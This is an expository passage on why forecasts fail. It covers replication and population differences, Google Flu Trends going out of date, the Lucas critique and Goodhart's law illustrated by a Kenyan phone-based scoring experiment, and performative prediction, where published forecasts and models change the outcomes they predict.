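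These results count against the idea that variation in effects between samples explains most failed replications. A finding that failed overall because it holds only in certain populations should have appeared in some samples and not in others. But only one of the effects that averaged close to zero varied significantly between samples. Most of the variation was in findings with large average effects, which had replicated.

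Bryan and colleagues could reply that the samples were too alike. They criticise a similar network of laboratories for relying on easily recruited volunteers. The objection is reasonable, but it makes their explanation hard to test, because the effect could always exist in some population nobody has sampled.

Vivalt's evaluations varied more partly because two programmes with the same name can be quite different. Small details can matter, as Bryan and colleagues show with two attempts to help American families apply for student aid. College enrolment rose by eight percentage points when a tax company filled in most of the form for parents, but there was no detectable effect when families were only directed to a website and told that their tax data could be used to fill in the form. *Sign congruence external validity and replication* shows that we can learn about populations from a difference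 between two studies' results only if the studies have essentially the same design. Consistent with this, a review described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn't Fit All* found that results varied a lot across 150 collections of loosely related studies but only moderately across close replications.

Even the same treatment can have different effects in different countries. Many parents want both a boy and a girl, so those whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. *From Local to Global* (2019) uses this as a natural experiment, which researchers can repeat across countries and years because the sex of the children is close to random everywhere. The effects on family size and on parents' work varied considerably. Characteristics of the families and countries explained some of the variation, so researchers could use them to improve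 a forecast for a new country, but much remained unexplained.

### Findings from other cultures

In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had been generalising from an unusual group. In leading journals, 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. Henrich and colleagues called people from such societies WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and collected evidence that they often differ from other people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. American players typically offered close to half, while Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter, which the other player almost always accepted.

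Later evidence has been mixed. *Many Labs 2* found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples, although Western researchers had first reported most of the findings it tested, using Western samples. One of Henrich and colleagues' best-known examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. They cited 1960s studies in which it barely affected San foragers in the Kalahari. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued in 2025 that those results were unreliable, partly because other animals also see the illusion. The growth mindset findings may be less likely to hold in other populations. *Relationships between growth mindsets and math achievement across socioeconomic status* notes that replications in Chinese populations found little or no link between growth mindsets and the expected academic outcomes.

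A forecaster cannot assume that a finding is universal or that it applies only to the population studied. Findings about basic perception seem to carry over better than findings about behaviour that depends on local customs about sharing, but the only way to be sure about a particular finding is to test it in the new population.

### Findings that go out of date

In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach had called for something like Bryan and colleagues' revolution, asking psychologists to find out which treatments suit which people instead of giving everyone the treatment that works best on average. By 1975 he was disappointed. Von Hippel and Schuetze recount his complaint that similar studies kept finding different moderators. Cronbach suspected that the moderators had moderators of their own, and he compared the search to entering "a hall of mirrors that extends to infinity". For example,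 a teaching method might suit anxious students only with a certain kind of teacher in a certain kind of school.

Combining moderators soon leaves very few people in each group, as combining survey answers did in the Fragile Families Challenge. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 types of student. If the 6,320 lower-achieving students in the growth mindset experiment were spread evenly across those types, there would be about six of each, and only about three of those would have taken the growth mindset course.

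Cronbach's second worry was that some early findings about people may stop being true before researchers have collected enough data to work out the moderators. He compared this to building a large battery one cell at a time while the first cells lose their charge. Physicists don't have this problem, he wrote, because statements about atoms stay true for so long. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner had described an example in 1958. Early American studies found that working-class mothers were more permissive with their babies than middle-class mothers, but after the Second World War the difference reversed.

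Reweighting can correct for this only if nothing but the mix of people has changed. If middle-class mothers have become more permissive, the effect within the group has changed, and the old data don't show by how much.

Google Flu Trends is a well-documented example of a predictive model that went out of date. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The official figures took one to two weeks to appear, while search data were available within a day. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with several years of official figures and kept the 45 that matched best. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures that the engineers had held back for testing.

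In spring 2009, Google's flu model missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but it then began to overestimate flu levels. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reported that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, they were about double the official figures. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

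Lazer and colleagues suggested two reasons. With 50 million search terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to match by chance or because they were popular in winter. For example, the engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led people to search for flu more often when they weren't ill. The test on held-back data could not have revealed this second problem, because it used searches from before the changes.

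Projecting forward from official flu figures that were two weeks old gave better estimates than Google's search-based model. Combining the two was better still, so the searches were still useful as long as someone kept correcting the model with recent data. These corrections were possible because new flu figures came out every week. A school that predicts its nine-year-olds' grades at fifteen has to wait six years to find out whether its model still works.

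## What happens to a prediction when people adapt to new rules and incentives?

Lenders have a harder problem than Google's engineers did, because hardly anyone searches for flu symptoms to change a flu estimate. If borrowers learn that a lender favours people who make many phone calls, some will make more calls, and the number of calls will become a worse guide to who repays. If the lender then corrects its model, borrowers have a new rule to adapt to.

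### Why behaviour can change when aims do not

Suppose a woman has driven across the same bridge at eight every morning for five years because it is the fastest free route to work. When the city introduces a £6 toll, she switches to the train. She still wants to get to work quickly and cheaply, but all 1,200 of her recorded crossings date from when the bridge was free. A model trained on those crossings would still predict that she drives across the bridge, and it would be wrong every morning after the toll began.

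Behaviour depends on people's options, on the rules that attach costs and rewards to those options, and on what people believe about both. Beliefs matter separately from the rules, so if the woman hasn't heard about the toll, she will drive to the bridge as usual.

People can also adapt in different ways. The woman might learn from experience, paying the toll for a few weeks and trying the train before switching. She might recalculate as soon as the city announces the toll, and switch on the first day. Or she might copy a colleague who has already switched. Learning usually appears in the data as a gradual drift, which gives forecasters some warning. Recalculation can change behaviour overnight, and copying may stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

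People adapt to prediction rules in lending. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a fraudster who spent months testing a lender's approval rules with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Most borrowers don't need to experiment because they can copy other people's methods. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), mentions a quick search that found over 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score".

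### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to advise governments on policy. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that this advice was unreliable. The models' equations summarised the decisions of households and firms. Those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy will change the decisions and therefore the equations.

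Lucas accepted that this seldom matters for short-term forecasts. A model may forecast next quarter very well under the current policy and still be useless for comparing that policy with another. Reweighting wouldn't fix this, because the mix of people is the same.

The Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had made the argument decades earlier. In 1938, Frisch discussed whether economic relationships were "autonomous", meaning that they would survive changes elsewhere in the economy. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Haavelmo compared economic relationships to the one between a car's speed and the pressure on its accelerator. A driver can measure that relationship exactly by testing the car on a flat, dry road. But the test doesn't show how the engine works, and the relationship may fail as soon as some part of the car changes.

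Lucas's best-known target was the belief that governments could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. A simple example shows what is wrong with it. Suppose output rises above its normal level by half of any unexpected inflation, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products:

$$\text{gain in output} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, both in per cent. For many years people expect 2%, while actual inflation varies by chance. In a year with 6% inflation, output is ½ × (6 − 2) = 2% above normal. An economist who has data on inflation and output, but not on expectations, will find that

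$$\text{gain in output} = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi - 1$$

This equation fits every past year perfectly. It would also fit any years the economist had held back for testing, since people expected 2% inflation in those years too. So the government decides to keep inflation at 6%, hoping for 2% more output every year. Once people expect 6%, the gain is ½ × (6 − 6) = 0. While they still expect 6%, raising output 2% above normal would take 10% inflation, and returning to 2% inflation would push output 2% below normal.

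How quickly the gain disappears depends on how people adapt. In the table below, people who learn from experience close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year. Those who recalculate believe the government's announcement from the start. When firms copy each other, 5% expect 6% inflation in the first year, and the share then rises to 20%, 60% and 95%.

| Year of 6% inflation | Gain with learning | Gain with recalculation | Gain with copying |
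|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0% | 0.1% |

The old equation forecasts 2% in every cell. Even a forecaster who knew that the gain would eventually vanish would need to know how people form their expectations to predict the first few years correctly.

### Looking for parameters that policy doesn't change

A policy-invariant parameter is a quantity in a model of behaviour that stays the same when the policy changes. In the inflation example, the ½ is policy-invariant, but the −1 isn't, because it equals −½ times the 2% that people used to expect. When they expect 6%, it becomes −3.

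Lucas's followers tried to build models entirely from such parameters, which they called "deep" and which describe people's preferences, the available technology and people's resources. Economists estimate these parameters from past data, work out what people would choose under the new policy, and add up their choices. The same method could be used for the bridge. Suppose the train costs as much as driving without a toll but takes half an hour longer, and we know that the woman values half an hour at £4. We could then forecast that she would pay a £3 toll but not a £6 one, even though we have never seen her face a toll.

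It is hard to know which parameters are deep, and even the ½ might change. In 1973, Lucas compared 18 countries and found that extra spending raised output much less in countries such as Argentina, where spending and prices were very volatile. Firms there had presumably learned that price rises were usually due to inflation.

Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on an economics blog, calls it "mind-boggling" that anyone thinks these models escape Lucas's objection. The models typically combine many people's plans into one and assume that everyone correctly anticipates future prices. Combining people can cause errors by itself, because a policy can change the combined person's behaviour without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose half of all income goes to people who save 20% of it and half to people who save nothing. The combined person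 saves 10%. If a tax reform raises the savers' share of income to 70%, the combined person saves 14%.

In *Are Deep Parameters Stable*, Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) examined small models of the American economy that economists use to analyse monetary policy. They tested whether the models' supposedly deep parameters stayed the same when the policy regime changed. Some models that included people's expectations about the future were less stable than simpler ones that used only past values, and the simpler models also fitted the data better.

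This was awkward for Lucas's followers, but it doesn't refute his argument. A parameter estimated from a wrong theory of behaviour may well shift when policy changes, whatever economists call it. It is harder to explain why the simple models held up. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2005) notes that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, seems to have changed its behaviour over the preceding decades, yet statistical tests often found no break in models based on past values. Rudebusch attributes this to the policy changes being fairly small and the relationships in these models not being very sensitive to them. Lucas could therefore be right in principle even if the effect is too small to detect.

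The tests may also have missed real breaks. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated an economy in which the central bank's policy changed by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had. The change altered both the relationships in a simple model and the size of its errors. Once they allowed for the change in the size of the errors, they found the Lucas critique did matter in practice.

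So old relationships can be good enough for forecasting the effects of small policy changes, though economists disagree about how small the changes have to be. Governments most need forecasts for policies unlike any in the data, and none of these tests shows that the relationships would hold under such a policy.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, a year before Lucas's paper appeared, the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a related warning about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

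The law describes how people adapt to a measure that decides what they get. For example, a lender might notice that people who earn more also make more calls, and start to reward calls. Borrowers who want a loan can then either earn more or make more calls, and making calls is much easier. A published forecast can also change behaviour, but it can do so without offering any reward.

If everyone responded equally, the measure would still work. Suppose high earners make 40 calls a week and low earners make 20. If they all add 30, the totals are 70 and 50, and the lender only has to raise the cut-off. Differences in how people respond make the measure less reliable. A low earner who adds 30 calls reaches 50 and looks richer than a high earner who adds none. The lender can't tell how much of a high total comes from income and how much from skill or interest in gaming the rule.

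Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for a welfare programme. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the country's health and social security budget. They also cite a study from Indonesia, where a new census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report their ownership of them by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer.

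A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. If students try to raise their exam marks by studying the subject, their knowledge grows too. But they may memorise past papers instead if that is easier, and their marks can then rise without a matching gain in knowledge.

### The phone experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested both the problem and a remedy in a field experiment in Nairobi. They modelled it on apps that decide who gets a loan by analysing how people use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them.

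The researchers recruited 1,557 adults, who installed the app on their own phones. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts, and sent each participant a weekly "challenge". Some challenges required no action, while others paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

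The researchers used the early weeks to estimate how easily people could change each behaviour. In their model, someone who naturally makes x₀ calls a week can make x calls instead, at a cost of ½c(x − x₀)², where c measures how hard calls are to change. If each call earns a reward of β, the person keeps adding calls until the next one would cost more than it earns, which gives

$$x = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

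This applies Lucas's remedy on a small scale. The reward β is the policy, while x₀ and c are supposed to stay the same whatever the reward is. The estimates of c, in cents, were 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. A reward of one cent per text or call would therefore lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. Incoming messages were harder to change than outgoing ones. People in the top tenth for ease of gaming found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as people in the bottom tenth.

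The researchers then compared two kinds of scoring rule. The ordinary rule gave weight to the features that best predicted a characteristic in the weeks without rewards. The adjusted rule also accounted for how people were likely to respond, so it relied less on behaviour that was easy to change. For example, the ordinary rule for predicting income included incoming texts, but the adjusted rule left them out.

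In the final stage, the app randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. People who saw the rule learned how much each call or text was worth and could try out different amounts on a calculator. The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict. The error is the gap between what a participant received and what they would have received if the payment had been based on their true characteristic.

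| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without rewards | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewards, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, but disclosing the adjusted rule instead limited the increase to 9.3%. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), although for income alone it easily could be.

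A lender with data only from the weeks without rewards would have picked the wrong rule, because the ordinary rule was slightly more accurate in those weeks.

Participants needed to know the rule to exploit it. When they did, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded. When they knew only which type of person to imitate, 61% were in the opposite direction. Many of these estimates are imprecise, but participants seem to have been bad at guessing how a high earner uses a phone. Keeping the ordinary rule secret therefore protected it for a while, though it might not have stopped someone who had 30 SIM cards and several months to work it out.

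The model of behaviour was more useful for choosing a rule than for forecasting its error. When the rules were disclosed, it predicted an error of $4.02 for the adjusted rule, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64. In the study's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that it may not need very precise estimates of how people will respond.

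The experiment probably understates what people could do with more time. Challenges changed from week to week, so participants had little opportunity to learn from experience or copy others. To compensate, the researchers held focus groups on the easiest ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants when they joined. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence test results, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a good credit score would lose.

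Many companies deal with gaming by retraining their models on recent data. This works if people adapt once and then stop, but each new rule creates new incentives. In a simulation with invented data, Björkegren and colleagues began with a rule whose average squared error rose from 0.27 to nearly 4,000 when the simulated people adapted to it. Retraining once cut the error to 626, and retraining three times cut it to 4.4. After 1,000 rounds it was 1.96, still slightly above the 1.94 of a rule that allowed for gaming from the start. In later simulations using the Kenyan estimates, the retrained rule did almost as well as the one that allowed for gaming after about four rounds, but then began to get worse.

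### Why past behaviour may not reveal the next choice

The Kenyan researchers could run experiments to find out how people respond to rewards, but often a forecaster can only watch. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could learn about an ideal decision-maker, or agent, by watching it. Their agent is an AI system that always chooses what it expects to work best. Its beliefs about the effects of its choices are exactly right in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer knows its goal and has unlimited data on its choices and their results.

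Even then, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do when the environment changes. In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so the system prefers A. The patients then start taking a second drug, which raises the share with good blood pressure from 40% to 100%.

The system's choice depends on what it believes will happen to the other 60%, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree on everything the observer has recorded but lead to opposite choices:

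| Expected success | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, either set of beliefs | 60% | 40% | A |
| After it, first set of beliefs | 80% | 20% | A |
| After it, second set of beliefs | 40% | 80% | B |

More data of the same kind would not help, because both sets of beliefs already fit the data perfectly.

In the old data, A worked for all of the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, and B worked for half of them. After the change, A must therefore succeed in at least 40% of all patients and B in at least 20%. Each could also succeed in anywhere from none to all of the remaining 60%, so A's overall success rate is between 40% and 100%, and B's is between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

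The prediction would be safe if the new condition had already been common. Suppose 90% of patients had good blood pressure before the change. Suppose also that patients who had good blood pressure and for whom A worked made up 80% of all patients, compared with 30% for B. After the change, A would succeed in at least 80% of patients and B in at most 40%, so the agent would certainly choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test, and also that watching the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the agent knows that something has changed without knowing how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

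These theorems are about AI systems. They would apply to a person only if that person chose whatever they expected to work best, based on consistent beliefs about cause and effect that were accurate in familiar situations. The observer would also have to know what the person wants and have seen them try every option in every familiar circumstance. No one fully fits this description. People misjudge even familiar risks, and a doctor may care about avoiding complaints as well as curing patients.

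Relaxing the assumptions mostly makes prediction harder. In the medical example, the expected advantage of A over B ranges from −40 to +80 percentage points under the original assumptions. If the agent's beliefs about the familiar environment are only roughly right, the paper's calculated range widens to −55 to +88. If the observer has no idea how the agent's real goal relates to the one they can measure, past behaviour is no help in predicting the next choice. Habit, however, can make prediction easier. A doctor who has prescribed A for twenty years may keep prescribing it without considering the second drug, and would then be easier to predict than the ideal agent.

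Forecasters can also ask people what they believe and intend, which the theorems don't consider. In the Dutch fertility competition, asking people whether they wanted a child produced better forecasts than using decades of records about their lives. Asking about responses to an unfamiliar rule may be less reliable. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, how Kenyans would change their phone use if they were paid to. The answers implied estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change, which had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's estimates. Respondents generally overestimated how easily people would change their behaviour.

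## Can a published prediction come true if people react to it?

Björkegren and colleagues paid people in Nairobi to react to a scoring rule, but people also react to forecasts that offer them no reward. A driver who hears that a road will be jammed takes another one, and a depositor who hears that a bank will fail withdraws their savings. The forecaster has to predict how people will react to the forecast, which seems to require knowing what the forecast will be before choosing it.

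In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that people's reactions to published forecasts made it impossible to forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his argument in *Performative Prediction*. Any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. If a respected institute forecasts a wheat shortage, for example, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent it. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all forecasts about society, but not forecasts of natural events such as eclipses, which happen regardless of what is forecast.

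### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Some forecasts are valuable because they lead people to prevent what was predicted. The economist Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people often consult soothsayers hoping to avoid what the soothsayers foresee.

The sociologist Robert Merton described how a false prediction can come true because people believe it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, depositors believe a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money. The bank then fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

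Even in astronomy, people's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, points out that forecasting a comet's return might lead people to intercept and destroy the comet. In Scriven's view, social forecasts differ because the people who falsify them are often the people they describe.

In hospitals, a prediction can help cause the outcome it forecasts or help prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor forecast, the patient may die as a result. Another model predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, and staff give those patients extra care that keeps them at home. The first model will look accurate and the second inaccurate, although the second did more good.

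A self-fulfilling forecast can also help people coordinate. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, and chip makers then adopted it as a shared timetable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore's explanation that every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

Forecasters sometimes withhold a prediction because they fear its effect. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at the Harvard Economic Service noticed that its charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Professor W. L. Crum later said that he had left this out of the published report, partly because he feared that a gloomy forecast would itself harm the economy.

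### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a public forecast can come true even if people react to it, as long as the forecaster publishes a number that already allows for their reaction.

Suppose a radio station forecasts every Friday how full a beach car park will be on Saturday. Without a forecast, 80% of the spaces would fill. Each 10 points in the published forecast put off enough drivers to lower the outcome by 5 points:

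outcome = 0.8 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast that 80% of the spaces will fill is correct if the station keeps it private, but if the station publishes it, enough people stay away that only 40% fill. If the station publishes a forecast f, the share of spaces that fill is 0.8 − 0.5f. The forecast is therefore correct after publication when f = 0.8 − 0.5f, which gives f = 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 53%. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

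Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce Simon's argument that a fixed point, a forecast that comes true after people react to it, exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes. On a graph with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and outcomes from 0 to 1 up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The curve of outcomes starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

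This shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. If the station doesn't know how drivers react, it might publish last Saturday's outcome as its next forecast. The table shows what happens if it does, first with the drivers above and then with drivers who react twice as strongly, for whom the outcome is 1 − forecast.

| Week | Forecast, weaker reaction | Outcome | Forecast, stronger reaction | Outcome |
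|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With the weaker reaction, the gap between the forecast and 0.53 halves every week. With the stronger one, the forecast alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 for ever, although a forecast of 0.5 would come true. The station could reach 0.5 by publishing the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. Its forecasts would then be 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.5 every week after that.

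Sometimes any of several different forecasts could also come true if published. In Merton's example of a bank, a forecast that hardly anyone will withdraw their money may come true, and so may a forecast that nearly everyone will. A trusted forecaster who publishes one of them therefore partly chooses what happens to the bank.

### When no forecast comes true

Scriven objected that reactions to election forecasts often jump. Suppose 52% of voters favour a candidate, but 4% of all voters will desert if a poll shows the candidate winning, because they only wanted to register a protest. A forecast above 50% produces a vote of 48%, and any other forecast produces 52%, so no forecast is correct. A jump at 50% is plausible because that is where the predicted winner changes. However, if only 1% of voters would desert, a forecast of 51% would come true.

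Decision-makers create similar jumps when they act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of American schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level. Suppose a school's students are all alike, and it helps everyone with a forecast of 70% or less. With help 85% of them graduate, and without it 60% do. No single forecast can be right, because any forecast of 70% or less leads to 85% graduating, and any higher forecast leads to 60% graduating.

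The school can still make its forecasts correct on average by choosing them at random. If it gives 42% of students a forecast of 70% and the rest a forecast of 71%, the average forecast is about 70.6%, and about 70.6% of students graduate.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always make calibrated forecasts, however people's outcomes depend on those forecasts. Calibrated forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and within whichever groups the forecaster chose to check. The forecaster makes a long series of forecasts, correcting for earlier errors along the way, and then picks one of the resulting rules at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. The proof assumes that forecasts change only outcomes, so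 it doesn't cover borrowers who change the characteristics they are scored on to get a better score.

This answers Morgenstern, but the school example shows that calibration may guarantee little. Among students with a 70% forecast, 85% graduate, compared with 60% of those with a 71% forecast. Both forecasts are badly wrong, and the errors cancel only if we treat 70% and 71% as practically the same. The school is also deciding by lottery who gets help.

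In a more extreme example from Perdomo, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% and very slightly more is calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.25. Always guessing the average outcome would do equally well, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster always said 100% instead, the event would happen 99% of the time and the error would fall to 0.01. The out-of-sample R² would still be about zero, because the outcome would hardly vary and guessing its average would do just as well. R² therefore can't be used to tell whether a forecaster has made outcomes more predictable.

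### Models that change their own data

Banks, schools and hospitals use models that make a separate forecast for each person. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed a theory, called performative prediction, of how such models affect the people they describe. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the name comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I promise" is performing an act rather than describing one.

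Most machine learning assumes that a model does not affect the cases it will later predict. The new theory instead uses a distribution map, D, which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once each model θ is in use. The map covers unintended effects as well as borrowers who manipulate their scores. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers who follow a navigation app onto the fastest route and make it slow.

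There are two ways for a model to be the best one. A stable model has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. An optimal model has the lowest error when every model is tested on its own data. In symbols, where Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data from distribution D:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big) \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\theta)\big)$$

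Suppose a bank forecasts the same default rate θ for a group of similar borrowers and charges them more interest when θ is higher. The extra interest pushes some of them into default, so the true default rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ.

| Forecast default rate | True default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.19 |

The stable forecast is 20%, because it comes true. The optimal forecast is 0%, which is always too low but prevents many defaults by keeping interest rates down. If the bank starts at 0% and keeps retraining on its latest data, its forecasts rise to 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on towards 20%. Each new model fits the latest data better than the previous one, but the error eventually rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and twice as many borrowers default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because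 they always fit the data they produce.

The 2020 theory also shows when retraining settles down. If the error measure is smooth and curves upwards on either side of its minimum, retraining always reaches a single stable model as long as

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how much a change in the data alters the slope of the error, and γ how sharply the error curves upwards. When the model is a single number and the error is squared, β and γ cancel, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The bank's ε is 0.5, so each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable forecast, and ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. For the drivers who reacted more strongly, ε was 1, and the forecasts never settled.

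A forecaster can therefore reduce errors by fitting the present data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. Suppose the bank is at the stable forecast of 20% and considers switching to 0%. On its present data, the switch would raise the error from 0.16 to 0.20, so an analyst who tested the new forecast only on old records would reject it. But the lower interest would then reduce defaults, and the error would fall to 0.10.

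Steering helps the borrowers in this example, but it can do harm. The hospital model that predicts deaths becomes more accurate if doctors give up on the patients it marks as hopeless. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also worry that digital platforms can push people to consume what benefits the platform, and then predict that consumption well.

### Finding a stable model

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a stable model becomes abruptly harder around the threshold of 1, as people react more strongly. Beyond it, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for this. The result holds even when the error is squared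 and people's reactions are linear. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since a forecaster with only one, like the radio station, can solve the equation in one line of algebra.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models, as the school did. They prove that a stable mixture always exists and that common learning methods find it, even when people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. For example, the forecast could be a number between 0 and 1, with an outcome of 1 if it is ½ or less and 0 if it is higher. If the first forecast is 0, retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all the outcomes so far gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, which approaches ½. No single forecast would have had a noticeably lower error on the same outcomes,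 so choosing at random among these forecasts is stable. But it is not very useful, because the outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1 and the forecasts keep missing by about ½.

Finding a stable mixture also takes many trials, each of which requires putting a new model into use and seeing how people react. A large social media platform might manage only a few dozen trials a year, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026). The paper's method needs far fewer trials than earlier methods, but the number is still roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of digits of accuracy required, which is a lot for a model with thousands of parameters.

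Forecasters often test a model on some people before using it on everyone, but those people's reactions can make the test a poor guide to how the model will work elsewhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with German employment records. A job centre predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and sends those people on training courses, which may help them find work. The more people the centre sends, the more it changes the population and the weaker the guarantee that its model will work elsewhere. In the worst case, people in the trial react in ways that make the forecasts come true, while everyone else reacts in ways that make them false. The guarantee allows for that worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller.

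### Measuring the effect of a forecast

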